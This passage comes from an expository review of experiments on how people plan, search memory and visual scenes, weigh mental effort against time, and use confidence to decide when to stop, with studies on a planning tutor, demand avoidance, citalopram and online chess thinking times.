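Before any clicks, every route is worth 0 points on average. Someone who uncovers a first-step location finds a gain half the time, averaging 7.5 points, and can take a route through it. Otherwise she can take a different route, still worth 0 on average. The first click therefore gains her 3.75 points on average and costs 1 point. After that, the best policy is to keep clicking along whichever unfinished route seems best, and to settle for a lower total as she makes more clicks, because less remains to discover.

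### How people clicked

The 51 participants averaged 6.54 points per problem, compared with 9.33 for the best policy. They took the best route given what they had uncovered on 98.6% of problems, so nearly all of the shortfall came from how they planned.

Callaway and colleagues then tested how well different search rules predicted each click. On their measure, random clicking scores 0% and perfect prediction scores 100%:

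| Rule | What the planner looks at next | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Whatever has the highest value of computation | 11.5% |
| Best-first search | The route that looks best so far | 8.3% |
| Breadth-first search | All the first steps, then all the second steps | 6.4% |
| Depth-first search | One route to its end, then back up one step at a time | 6.2% |
| Progressive deepening | One route to its end, then from the start again | 6.2% |
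| Directed cognition | The clicks along one route that would gain most if no more followed | 1.7% |

All the scores are low, partly because many locations are interchangeable and no rule could predict which of them a person would click. Some of the best policy's lead may come from a better stopping rule rather than a better order of search, because the four classic rules stopped at a fixed aspiration level or when every remaining route looked bad enough.

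About 45% of people's choices to click or stop differed from the best policy, yet their choices captured 87% of the attainable value of computation, so most of the errors were small. In 65.5% of these errors, people clicked on the wrong location. They stopped too early in 28.3% and too late in 6.3%. Impatience doesn't obviously explain the early stopping, because everyone had to spend at least seven seconds on each problem.

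People also preferred to look at locations in the order they would visit them. They chose first-step locations far more often than second-step ones (72.6% compared with 10.0%), although both give the same amount of information about the same two routes. After finding a large gain at the first step, they tended to look at the next step, whereas the best policy is to skip to the end of the route. Callaway and colleagues suggest that imagining an action in a distant state takes more effort than imagining one in the present. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

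### Changing where the large rewards are

A second experiment was a harder test of the theory. For one group, the first step could gain or lose at most 4 points, the second at most 8 and the last at most 48. The other group had these ranges in reverse order. By the same calculation as before, checking a last step in the first group's map gains 18 points on average, while checking a first step gains only 1.5. A good planner in that group should therefore check the last steps first.

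People planned backward when the large rewards were at the end. In that case, 95.0% of first clicks were on a final location, compared with 0.3% when the large rewards came first. People who found the highest possible reward at the end of a route stopped clicking at that point 81.6% of the time, as the best policy does. None of the classic rules predicts this backward planning. Directed cognition does, and it predicted the clicks second best, after the best policy.

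This is good evidence that people adapt the direction of their planning, but the conditions favoured this result. The researchers told participants where the large rewards would be and had them practise on ten maps with every value visible. They also excluded 16 of the 69 people they recruited, for failing a quiz or for never clicking during training. Someone who never clicks may prefer not to plan, so the exclusions could make people look more willing to plan than they are.

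In later experiments, the researchers replaced the fee with a three-second wait and tested the models on problems they had not used for fitting. Of 95 people, 45 matched the best policy most closely, 41 matched a version of best-first search and 9 matched something else. Best-first search was nearly optimal in that task, so a match to either is evidence that people planned well. Participants still preferred to look forwards when they planned a road trip by typing in city names to see hotel prices. They looked up a city out of travel order only 7.2% of the time, though more often when that was more useful.

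### Whether clicks stand in for thoughts

The display makes planning easier by showing every possible route and keeping an exact value for each location in view. Simon's chess player has to generate the positions, judge how good they are and remember the judgements. Someone who can remember only three moves ahead may need a different strategy from someone who can read the values off a screen.

Each click stands for a step of thinking, and the experimenters also set its fee in advance. This makes the experiment a stricter test of whether people weigh costs against benefits, but a weaker test of how they weigh the effort of thinking.

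People preferred to look forwards even though the task did nothing to encourage it, which is one reason to treat their clicks as evidence about planning. They probably brought this preference from ordinary planning, where they often have to work forwards from the present to find out which outcomes are possible. The clicks seem to show how people direct a search when they know what they could find and can see what they have found. They are much weaker evidence that people plan nearly as well in their heads.

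### Teaching people to plan

If people learn how to plan from experience, they should learn faster when someone corrects their planning as well as their decisions. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, built a computer tutor to test this. They used the map with large rewards at the end. The tutor compared the value of each click with that of the best available click. After a poor click, it imposed a delay, longer for worse mistakes, and highlighted where the person should have looked. It also corrected people who stopped clicking too early or too late.

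Other participants learned only whether they had moved in the right direction, or practised without feedback. Everyone then took a test without help. On the scale below, 0 is the score of someone who picks routes at random and 100 is the score of the best strategy, or a close approximation to it:

| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of map | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
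| Longer flight-planning problem | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight-planning problem a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Training and test on maps with equally large rewards at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Road trip with hotel prices | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

On the first test, people taught by the tutor began at the end of a route 97.7% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those without feedback. This difference accounted for the whole improvement. Feedback on moves didn't help, probably because a person can move in the right direction by luck without learning which information to look for.

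The benefit shrank as the test became less like the training. In the road-trip task, the large differences in price were again at the end of the journey, in cities with an airport. Almost everyone in the tutor group had learned to plan backwards on the maps, but the group checked an airport city first on only 46.3% of road trips, compared with 39.4% for the groups that had practised without the tutor. The tutor group scored reliably higher than people who had practised without feedback, but not reliably higher than people who had received feedback on their moves. The researchers expect even less transfer outside the laboratory, where people get no hint that two tasks are related.

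A follow-up experiment found that people kept using the strategy in an environment where it had no particular advantage. The tutor taught them a good procedure but not when to use it, and under the adaptive decision-maker theory people need both. On maps with no pattern to exploit, even after training, only 16.8% of people's plans followed a sophisticated strategy close to the best one, compared with 0.6% without feedback. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) extends the method to larger problems in which people can observe only part of what matters.

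The training results also qualify the earlier success of the optimal model. People benefited from the tutor, which suggests that practice alone had not taught them the best policy.

### When to stop trying to remember

Someone trying to recall the names of people at a party has to decide when to give up. Davelaar, Harbison and colleagues (2012), in *Rational Search of Associative Memory*, proposed that people stop when the cost of another attempt outweighs its relative benefit. They keep a running total:

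*V* = *Q* + *b* × (words recalled) − *a* × (attempts made)

Here *b* is the benefit of a word, *a* is the cost of an attempt, and *Q* is a starting value that depends on motivation or time pressure. A person stops when *a* is greater than *b*/*V*. The more she has already gained, the less another word adds in proportion.

Simulations with this rule reproduced two patterns in how people recall lists. People who recall more words spend longer in total, but they give up sooner after the last word they recall. An older rule, which stops the search after a certain number of failed attempts, also reproduced both patterns.

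Unlike the value of computation, the formula contains no estimate of how likely the next attempt is to succeed. Each failed attempt lowers *V* and so raises *b*/*V*, which makes continuing look more worthwhile until the total drops below zero. This is odd, since people would presumably give up because they no longer expect to remember anything.

Davelaar and colleagues tested the broader idea by changing the payoffs. Forty-three people studied lists of 5 to 11 words, did two sums and then recalled the words aloud for as long as they liked. They gained points for each correct word and lost points for each second and each wrong word. After 16 lists, the payoffs improved for one group and worsened for the other.

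The points imply a simple standard. If a word earns 100 points and a second costs 100, it is worth continuing only while words come at a rate of at least one a second:

| Payoffs | Points per word | Points per second | Words per second needed to break even | Average score per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +100 | −100 | 1 | −23 and −36 (the two groups) |
| Better | +150 | −50 | ⅓ | +282 |
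| Worse | +50 | −150 | 3 | −161 |

People whose payoffs worsened spent less time searching and gave up sooner after recalling their last word, as predicted. But people whose payoffs improved did not search longer. Davelaar and colleagues suggest that people adjust their search when they are losing and otherwise keep searching as before. Another possible explanation is that longer searches would have found few extra words. The number of words recalled did not differ reliably between the groups, so the people who searched less had apparently been spending time on attempts that seldom succeeded.

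Participants were far from maximizing their points. With the worse payoffs, they lost 161 points a list, when giving up immediately would have scored them about zero. They may have felt that they were there to remember words, regardless of the points. The experiment shows that people respond to the penalty for searching memory, at least when it rises, but not that they stop at the best time. It also changed penalties and rewards together, so it can't separate their effects. And someone who gives up after a fixed number of failures could produce the same result by lowering that number when the payoffs worsen.

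### Finding an object in a virtual room

Visual search relies on *fixations*, which are pauses of the gaze on one spot. Each fixation takes time and gives a clear view of only a small area. In *A Resource-Rational Account of Human Eye Movements During Immersive Visual Search* (2026), Radulescu, van Opheusden and colleagues studied fixations in virtual reality. Twenty-one people saw an object, such as a pizza box, and then had eight seconds to find it in a furnished room among 55 to 112 other objects. They succeeded 75% of the time, after looking at 12.6 objects on average.

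In the researchers' model, a searcher starts out knowing where the objects are but not what they look like. Each fixation gives noisy information about the objects' features, which is less precise for objects farther from the centre of gaze. The searcher uses this information to update the probability that each object is the target. The searcher gains 1 point for finding the target and loses 0.01 points for each fixation.

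The researchers trained ten artificial neural networks to earn as many points as possible. All ten learned much the same policy, which was to look at the object most likely to be the target and stop when one object was likely enough. A simpler model with this rule built in earned about as many points, so the researchers compared that model with people.

The model matched people's overall accuracy and their mix of errors. Its median time to find the target was 2.88 seconds, compared with 2.95 for people. These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers fitted the model's rate of random lapses and assumed a simple relation between fixations and seconds. The model was only slightly better than chance at predicting which targets people would find, with a correlation of 0.25. It also predicted better than chance the order in which people looked at objects.

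How closely the model matched people depended heavily on which features it used to describe the objects. The researchers tried shape, colour, both together, and features from a neural network trained to recognise images. The network's features best matched how long people looked at each object, but they predicted the order of fixations no better than shape and colour together. The choice of features also affected how well the model searched. With shape and colour, it made about two fewer fixations but earned less. A mismatch between the model and a person may therefore mean either that the person searches badly or that the researchers chose poor features.

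The model includes no knowledge of where things usually belong. People look for a toaster on a counter, but this habit would not have helped them in the experiment, which placed objects at random. Radulescu and colleagues think such knowledge may explain why different rooms were difficult for people and for the model.

The results support the idea that people look at things resembling what they want to find. They provide less evidence about whether people weigh the cost of looking, because the researchers kept the cost of a fixation constant and many theories without this cost also predict that people will look at the object most likely to be the target.

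### Searching the wrong half

In simpler displays, many people look in places that can't help them. The psychologists Nowakowska, Clarke and Hunt showed this in 2017 with a screen of short lines. People had to decide whether the screen contained a target line, tilted 45 degrees to the right. On one half of the screen, the other lines had similar tilts, so the target would stand out without a direct look. On the other half, the tilts varied widely, so people had to search.

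The efficient strategy is to look only at the varied half. In *Does precrastination explain why some observers are suboptimal in a visual search task?*, Clarke, Nowakowska and colleagues (2024) report that about a third of people do this, while a similar number search the easy half first. Each fixation on the easy half adds about 360 milliseconds and provides no new information.

Irons and Leber found a similar inefficiency in 2016. When people could choose which of two targets to find, they chose the less efficient one on about 40% of trials. Zhang and Leber (2024), in *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, describe a later version with 54 coloured squares, each containing a digit. One target is in a red square and the other in a blue one, and people have to report only one. Each trial has about twice as many squares of one colour as of the other, so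 searching the rarer colour is quicker. In two experiments, people reported the target in the rarer colour on about 65% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from choosing without regard to how many squares there were of each colour. Individuals ranged from 14% to 99%.

*Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. A visible cue showed which of two groups of letters had an 80% chance of containing the target, but most people still chose inefficient eye movements.

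### Whether effort explains inefficient looking

Effort may explain why people don't always use the efficient strategy in the colour task, since they first have to judge which colour is rarer. In an earlier study by Irons and Leber, people who rated the efficient strategy as more effortful used it less. Zhang and Leber tested this explanation directly by letting people choose between two search tasks. In one, the cue was the name of the colour to search. In the other, the cue was "large" or "small", and people had to work out which colour it meant. They chose the task with the named colour 87% of the time. People were also faster and more accurate on that task, so in a second experiment Zhang and Leber gave them an extra second to look at the colours first. Accuracy became about equal and the difference in time shrank, but people still chose the named colour 75% of the time.

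Most people dislike judging which colour is rarer, but those who avoided the judgement more did not search less efficiently. The effort account predicts clearly negative correlations between avoidance and efficiency, whereas the observed correlations were 0.03 and 0.09. The test was not very sensitive, because most people avoided the judgement almost every time. Among the 37 people in the second experiment whose choices were more mixed, the correlation was −0.32, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also excluded 147 people across the two experiments, mostly for inaccurate answers, leaving 142 for analysis. Those excluded may have been more likely to put in little effort.

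People may also fail to use the efficient strategy because they don't know it. Zhang and Leber report that explaining it leads people to use it more often. If effort were the only obstacle, the explanation should make little difference, unless the effort is in discovering the strategy.

The results with the lines are harder to explain by effort. In the treasure hunt, people could be right to stop early if opening boxes took effort that the experiment didn't count. But a fixation that provides no information is a waste however little effort it takes, and more effort makes it a worse mistake. Only the effort of deciding where to look could justify it.

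Even that explanation must account for why the problem disappears in other displays. *Visual search habits and the spatial structure of scenes* mixed the easy and difficult patches instead of putting them on separate halves, and everyone then preferred the difficult patches. Nowakowska, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Search strategies vary between different types of stimuli*, replaced the lines with desktop icons on one half and identical folders on the other. Everyone searched efficiently, even when the researchers blurred the icons into unrecognisable blocks.

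A general reluctance to make an effort should also affect the same people in different tasks. A person's strategy is fairly stable within the line task and within the colour task, but Clarke and colleagues report at best a weak correlation between the two. *Stable individual differences in strategies within, but not between, visual search tasks* describes the same pattern. Clarke and colleagues also asked 200 people to fetch two heavy buckets, one near and one far. Some picked up the near one first and carried it farther than necessary, but this was not clearly related to how they searched the lines. Personality questionnaires predicted little either.

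Physical effort can change the order of a search. In *Easy does it*, people looking for a target among cubes they had to handle examined the light cubes before the heavy ones, even when the light ones were farther away. They could feel the difference in weight, whereas the line display gives people no sign that they have just wasted a third of a second.

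## Experiments on the cost of mental effort and the role of confidence

When people search too little, researchers can usually find an effort cost that explains it, as they did for the treasure hunt, but they seldom measure the effort separately. Both theories also assume that people can tell, at least roughly, when more thought would help. Other experiments test these assumptions more directly.

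### Choosing the easier task

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", under which an animal choosing between equally rewarding actions gradually learns to take the one that needs less physical effort. Many theories of decision making, including Payne, Bettman and Johnson's, assume that the same holds for mental effort. Kool, McGuire and colleagues pointed out in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010) that nobody seemed to have tested this directly.

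In their first experiment, 43 people chose between two decks of cards 500 times. Each card showed a blue or purple number. People had to say whether a blue number was less than five, or whether a purple number was even. In one deck, the colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time, so people could usually repeat the same judgement. In the other, it matched only 10% of the time, so they usually had to switch. The researchers did not tell them about this difference. People chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

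The researchers had told people that the session would last an hour however fast they worked, so that they wouldn't choose the easier deck just to finish sooner. Mistakes were slightly more common with the harder deck (2.6% compared with 1.7%), which might also have led people to avoid it. But the 14 people who made mistakes at a higher rate with the easier deck still drew from it 80% of the time. Twelve people who said they had never noticed that one deck switched more often chose the easier deck 71% of the time, so they were probably not just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

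People avoided other kinds of mental work too. In another experiment, 16 people checked subtractions and could choose problems with or without carrying a digit. They chose the problems without carrying 73% of the time, although each run lasted five minutes however fast they worked. Even before their first mistake in a run, they chose the easier problems 62% of the time.

A fixed session length does not completely rule out time as an explanation, because people may dislike spending longer on each answer. Kool and colleagues therefore designed a game in which the easier strategy took longer. The board had 88 squares, some of them filled, and players won by either filling or clearing the whole board, four squares at a time. The colour of the pieces determined which key added pieces and which removed them. A player who switched from filling to clearing had to reverse this rule, which takes effort.

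In about three quarters of the games, the number of pieces suddenly changed. For example, a player might be filling the board when all but 12 pieces disappear. Clearing the board would now take 3 key presses, and filling it would take 19. After changes like this, players stuck with the slower goal 43% of the time. At the start of a game, when they had no earlier goal to give up, they chose the slower one 34% of the time. A wish to finish quickly cannot explain this modest difference.

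The effect might still be a habit that has nothing to do with effort, since a player who has been pressing one key for blue may keep pressing it automatically. But when the researchers paid other players 1 or 10 cents for each completed game, the two figures were 32% and 30%, which did not differ reliably. Money should make little difference to a purely automatic habit, though the payment may also have made people pay more attention. Ten cents worked no better than one, perhaps because one cent had already removed nearly all of the effect.

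People differed in how strongly they avoided effort. In a group of 19, those who slowed down more when switching between judgements also tended to avoid switching more (correlation 0.54). This fits the finding by Bettman and colleagues that the same step is harder for some people than for others.

These experiments are good evidence that mental effort is a cost, but they do not show how large that cost is when someone chooses a flat. Kool and colleagues suggest using the same method to test whether people's dislike of an activity depends on the number of elementary information processes it takes, as the adaptive decision-maker theory requires. The dislike may also vary from task to task. Devine and colleagues (2025), whom Liu and colleagues cite in the study described below, found no evidence of a general tendency to avoid mental effort.

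Many people do crosswords for fun. Kool and colleagues compare these people to weightlifters, who accept the effort for the sake of other rewards. The comparison is plausible, but it means researchers can test the law of least mental effort only where the other rewards are small or equal.

### How hard to concentrate

If effort is costly, people have to decide how much of it a task deserves. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) proposed a formula for this decision in *The expected value of control*. It applies to *cognitive control*, which keeps people working towards a goal despite distractions and habits. In the standard example, a person has to name the colour of the letters when the word "green" is printed in red. This takes control because reading the word is automatic.

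The person has to choose what to concentrate on and how intensely. The *expected value of control* measures how worthwhile each combination is:

expected value of control = sum of (probability of each outcome × its value) − cost of control

The cost rises with intensity. Suppose slight, moderate and intense concentration produce the right answer 70%, 90% and 95% of the time, and their costs are equivalent to 0.5, 1.5 and 3 points. The expected value of each is then:

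| Points for a right answer | Slight | Moderate | Intense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 34.5 | 43.5 | 44.5 |

Slight concentration is best when a right answer earns 2 points, moderate when it earns 10 and intense when it earns 50. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach had compared strategies similarly. The newer theory compares levels of effort on a single task, so it can explain why someone might use the same strategy carefully on one occasion and carelessly on another.

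Effort is worthwhile only if it affects the outcome. If the points were given out at random, people would do best to concentrate only slightly, however many points were on offer. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* and found that people exert more control both when the reward is larger and when their performance has more influence on whether they get it.

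Shenhav and colleagues also proposed that a brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, calculates the expected value of control. Researchers still disagree about what this region does (Vriens, Vassena and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*), but the predictions about behaviour do not depend on its role.

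### Separating mental effort from time

Careful thought usually takes longer, so a dislike of effort can look like a dislike of delay. Lieder and Griffiths's 2017 model counts only the opportunity cost of time. *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) tested whether time alone could explain how much effort people put in.

In their experiments, people learned which key to press for each of several images. The researchers measured how much information about the image a person used in choosing a key. Someone who presses the same key every time uses 0 bits. Someone who always presses the right one of four keys, for four equally common images, uses 2 bits. In the model, people choose the number of bits that gives the highest value of:

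(expected reward − mental cost) ÷ (response time + wait before the next image)

Even if mental effort had no cost, the best amount of effort would depend on the wait between questions. Suppose a quick answer takes half a second and earns 0.5 points on average, while a careful one takes a second and earns 0.7. With no wait, quick answers earn 1 point a second and careful ones 0.7. With a two-second wait, quick answers earn 0.20 points a second and careful ones 0.23.

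People did use more bits when the waits were longer, and also when there were more images to tell apart or larger rewards. But they generally used fewer bits than would have earned them the most. The researchers compared three versions of the model, with no mental cost, with the same cost for every bit, and with a cost that rises with each further bit. The table scores how well each version predicts data left out of the fitting, and higher is better:

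| What varied | People | No mental cost | Same cost per bit | Rising cost per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait between images | 97 | −403.7 | 133.9 | 161.8 |
| Number of images (2, 4 or 6) | 99 | −417.6 | −141.6 | −104.8 |
| Number of images (2, 6 or 7) | 153 | −862.0 | −256.3 | −222.4 |
| Size of reward | 119 | −520.4 | −276.1 | −149.3 |

The experiment on rewards separates effort from time most clearly, because every trial lasted exactly 1.5 seconds, however quickly people answered. Getting every answer right instead of wrong was worth about $1.98 on average in one block of 100 trials and less than a tenth of a cent in the other. People used more bits when the reward was larger, so at least some of their effort was a choice.

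However, participants also made an effort for the tiny reward, when someone weighing only money against effort should have pressed keys without thinking. To make the model fit, Liu and colleagues assumed that a right answer in the badly paid block felt worth 75% as much as one in the well-paid block. They made this assumption after seeing the results, and they had not preplanned the comparison of cost models either.

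People may also have fallen short in the well-paid block partly because they could not do better. They had 60 practice trials to learn the four pairs and one second to give each answer. Someone who had not learned a pair could not use it, however hard they were willing to work. So although the experiments make it likely that people take mental effort into account as well as time, the size of the fitted cost is less certain.

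If each further bit does cost more than the last, people may stop well before they reach the limits of their memory. Many models of search instead assume that every step of thinking costs the same. These models could predict short searches well but overestimate how long people are willing to think about a hard problem.

### Raising serotonin

Another way to test the effort account is to change how burdensome effort feels. In *Boosting Serotonin Increases Information Gathering by Reducing Subjective Cognitive Costs*, Michely, Martin and colleagues (2023) tried to do this with citalopram, an antidepressant that boosts the brain chemical serotonin. For seven days, 33 healthy volunteers took 20 mg a day and another 33 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was taking the drug.

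On the first and last days, the volunteers played a game with 25 face-down cards in two colours. They could turn over as many as they liked before guessing which colour was more common. A wrong guess always lost 100 points. In half of the games, a right guess earned 100 points, however many cards they had turned over. In the others, a right guess earned 250 points minus 10 for each card turned over, so someone who guessed correctly after seven cards earned 180.

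Volunteers taking citalopram turned over more cards. The difference was clear in the games where turning over cards lost them points, but narrowly missed statistical significance in the games where it didn't. The difference was about as large after a single dose as after a week.

To find out why, the researchers fitted a model in which people plan ahead but pay a hidden cost for each card:

hidden cost of a card = *C* ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*n* − *p*)))

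Here *n* is the number of cards drawn so far, *p* is the point at which the cost starts to climb steeply, and *C* is the maximum cost. The drug reliably affected only *C*, which was smaller in the citalopram group. One sentence in the results reports the opposite effect for the games where cards cost points, but it contradicts the rest of the paper and is probably an error.

Michely and colleagues conclude that serotonin makes information gathering feel less effortful. They doubt that it makes people mind the time less, because the two groups responded equally fast. This is not a strong argument, because people who turn over more cards at the same speed spend longer on each game, as they would if they minded the time less. The fitted cost covers time, effort and anything else that makes people stop.

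Other results complicate the conclusion. In an earlier study, lowering serotonin changed people's searching in a similar direction. The researchers suggest that searching may be highest at a middle level of serotonin, but this would explain both results only if the volunteers in the two studies started on opposite sides of that level. The number of cards a person turned over was very stable from one week to the next (reliability of 0.92), but the model's parameters were less stable (0.43 to 0.76). The drug led people to search more, but it made no reliable difference to how many points they won.

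### Confidence as a signal to keep looking

To decide whether to think further, people need some idea of how much it will help as well as how much effort it will take. They could judge the benefit by how confident they feel, and look further when they are unsure.

Feelings may regulate memory search in this way. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025), a paper about reasoning in language models, summarises a theory by Nelson and Narens in which one mental process searches memory while another monitors its progress and controls when it stops. People use a *feeling of knowing*, the sense that an answer is in memory, to judge whether to keep trying. Davelaar and colleagues' stopping rule did not include an estimate of whether the next attempt was likely to succeed, and this feeling could provide one.

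It is hard to tell whether low confidence itself makes people look for more information, because people usually feel less confident when the problem is harder. Psychologists separated confidence from difficulty by giving people either weak or variable evidence. For example, ten lukewarm reviews of a flat would be weak evidence, and a mixture of glowing and terrible ones would be variable. People were equally accurate with both kinds but less confident when the evidence varied. When 20 people could ask to see more evidence before answering, they did so more often if the evidence varied, and 50 others did the same in a preregistered replication.

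*A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) linked seeking more information to brain activity that reflects confidence after a decision. This supports the idea that confidence guides search. But people were no more likely to be wrong when the evidence varied, so they may have searched more in those cases without having more need to.

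### When confidence is wrong

Suppose a right answer earns 100 points, a wrong one loses 100, and a person can spend 20 points to see the answer first. Seeing the answer first guarantees 80 points. Answering right away earns more on average only if the person is right more than 90% of the time.

| Chance of being right | How confident she feels | What she does | Average points | Best possible average |
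|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | Answers straight away | 60 | 80 |
| 95% | 80% | Checks first | 80 | 90 |

Overconfident people search too little, and underconfident people search too much. A researcher could easily mistake the effect of overconfidence for a dislike of effort. If an overconfident person refuses to give up 20 points for a check that would gain her 40, a researcher whose model assumes accurate confidence will infer that she dislikes the effort of checking at least as much as losing another 20 points, though she may not mind it at all.

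Confidence can also be right on average but fail to distinguish good answers from bad ones. According to *Metacognitive Computations for Information Search* (Schulz, Fleming and Dayan, 2021), people whose confidence is less informative in this way should sometimes search for more information and sometimes for less, depending on how their confidence arises.

A simpler example shows how the price of checking can also decide the direction. Two people are each right 80% of the time. One can tell her good answers from her bad ones, so half of them feel 98% certain and half feel 62% certain, and these feelings are accurate. The other feels 80% certain about everything. If both make the best use of their confidence:

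| Price of a check | Can tell: checks | Can tell: average points | Cannot tell: checks | Cannot tell: average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Half of her answers | 88 | All of them | 80 |
| 50 | Half of her answers | 73 | None of them | 60 |

A person who cannot tell whether her answers are right checks them more often than someone who can when checking takes little effort, and less often when it takes a lot. In both cases she is making the best of poor information about her own answers. How often someone checks therefore does not show how well she monitors her thinking. To measure that, researchers have to ask how confident she is before she decides whether to check, and compare her confidence with how often she is right.

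### Settling for less confidence

People may also settle for less confidence as time passes, according to the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman's *diminishing criterion model* (2014). Someone who is 70% sure of an answer would keep thinking after ten seconds but might accept the answer after two minutes.

This is sensible if time without progress suggests that the problem is too hard. Suppose half of a set of puzzles are solvable, and each minute of thought has a 50% chance of solving a solvable one. The first minute on a new puzzle has a 25% chance of success. After two minutes without success, the next minute has only a 10% chance, and after four, about 3%. A person with a rough answer should therefore become more willing to accept it, even if every minute takes the same effort. In the treasure hunt, by contrast, players knew the odds from the start, so disappointing boxes gave them no reason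 to lower their standard.

The hidden cost in the card game could also explain this pattern. If each further card feels more costly than the last, people will guess on weaker evidence the longer they have searched. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to measure both how likely people think they are to make progress and how confident they are in their current answer.

When researchers fit models to infer changes in people's standards, a model with the wrong assumptions can also make ordinary choices look like deliberate adjustments. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) describes substantial evidence that people adjust how certain they must be before choosing, but challenges the evidence for another proposed form of control over decisions.

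People do not always give themselves enough time to think. In *Pause before action*, Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2025) asked people whether more than half of the squares in a grid were black. Some could answer straight away, while others had to wait 1 or 2.5 seconds for the answer options to appear. Both waits improved accuracy, but the shorter one gave much of the benefit with less irritation.

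### Tools that help people decide

A tool that makes thinking easier could lead people to think more carefully or let them do the same job with less work. The information systems researchers Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat found that people often use decision aids to save effort rather than to choose better. Both theories allow for this. A computer that does the arithmetic makes the weighted additive rule easier to use, but a person already satisfied with a shortcut may prefer to use the computer to make the shortcut even easier.

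Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, found that people searched more when they had help from an assistant based on a language model. People typed notes about what they had read, and the assistant summarised the notes on request. It then asked what mattered most to them or what they still needed to know. It did not recommend an option, and it let people decide where to look, unlike the planning tutor built by Callaway and colleagues, which told people where they should have looked.

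In the main experiment, 54 people chose between two options in each of three invented situations. Each option had 25 pieces of information, which people uncovered one at a time. They started with 120 points, lost 3 for each piece they uncovered and earned 50 for choosing the better option, with bonuses for identifying the most valuable pieces. The most important information came early, later after a misleading lull, or in random order. A third of the participants had no assistant, a third had one that summarized the main point (*gist*), and a third had one whose summaries kept the details (*verbatim*).

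People with the assistant chose the better option more often, especially when the information came in random order. They also uncovered about nine more pieces of information, which may not have been worthwhile. If accuracy rose by the estimated 18 percentage points, the better choices earned them about 9 more points on average, while the extra information cost about 28 points. Bonuses may have made up some of the difference.

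Quan and Chin offer weak evidence for their suggestion that gist summaries helped people avoid searching too much. In the two orders where they could define a best range for stopping, 44.4% of people with gist summaries stopped within it, compared with 41.7% of those with verbatim summaries, and the difference was far from statistically significant.

It is also unclear which part of the assistant helped. People who used it had to take notes and answer questions about their priorities, and either might improve a choice without any summary from a language model. A group that took notes and answered the questions without receiving summaries would have helped settle this. Each group had only 18 people, mostly young and well educated, who used the assistant in a single session. Before the main task, the researchers screened out anyone who chose the worse option in a simple card game, and those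 people might have needed more help.

People were more confident in the information they had found when they read gist summaries than when they read verbatim ones, but they were no more accurate overall. If people use confidence to decide when to stop, a summary that makes the evidence feel clearer than it is could lead them to stop too soon.

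## Evidence from chess, online shopping and puzzle records

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what counted as a good result and usually set the penalty for looking at information. Most participants were new to the task and had little to lose. Chess players and shoppers choose their own goals and spend their own time and money. Researchers can use their records to see whether people regulate their effort in similar ways outside the laboratory.

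### Thinking time in online chess

In timed chess, each player starts with a fixed amount of time and loses if it runs out, so time spent on one move can't be used on later ones. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games on the website Lichess. They left out roughly the first seven moves by each player, which people often know by heart.

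To estimate how much thinking could help in each position, they used Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human. They first had it choose a move after looking only one step ahead, as a stand-in for a player's first impression. They then had it search 15 steps deep, and treated the result as the truth about how good each move was:

benefit of thinking = chance of winning after the best move − chance of winning after the first-impression move

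Suppose the first impression is to capture a pawn, which gives a 30% chance of winning, and the deep search finds a defensive move that gives 55%. The benefit of thinking is then 25 percentage points. If the deep search also selects the capture, the benefit is zero.

Players thought longer when the benefit was larger, under all 11 of the site's standard time limits. As the benefit rose from zero to 40 percentage points, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games, or about 1.1% of the starting time in both cases. This is little extra thought for such a large gain, so players must either overlook many of these positions or find the better move quickly.

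A player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. They treated the value of each promising move as uncertain and averaged over what a deeper search might reveal. This expected benefit predicted thinking times better. Players thought longer in positions where it was high, even when the deep search confirmed the first impression. However, the researchers used the deep search to decide how uncertain each move's value was, so even this measure includes information that players did not have.

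The link between benefit and thinking time was modestly stronger among players with higher ratings. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced Stockfish's initial move choices with those of a program trained to imitate weaker players. This suggests that the pattern did not appear only because Stockfish's initial choices resemble those of strong players.

### The cost of clock time

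How much time a gain is worth depends on how the cost of time grows. In many laboratory tasks every second costs the same, so a gain twice as large justifies twice as much thought. In chess, a long think can leave too little time for the rest of the game. One cost function that Russek and colleagues consider is:

cost of thinking = *a* × (time spent ÷ time left)^*b*

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, for illustration, a player should be willing to spend at most:

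| Gain in chance of winning | With 60 seconds left | With 300 seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 6 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 4 percentage points | 12 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 16 percentage points | 24 seconds | 120 seconds |

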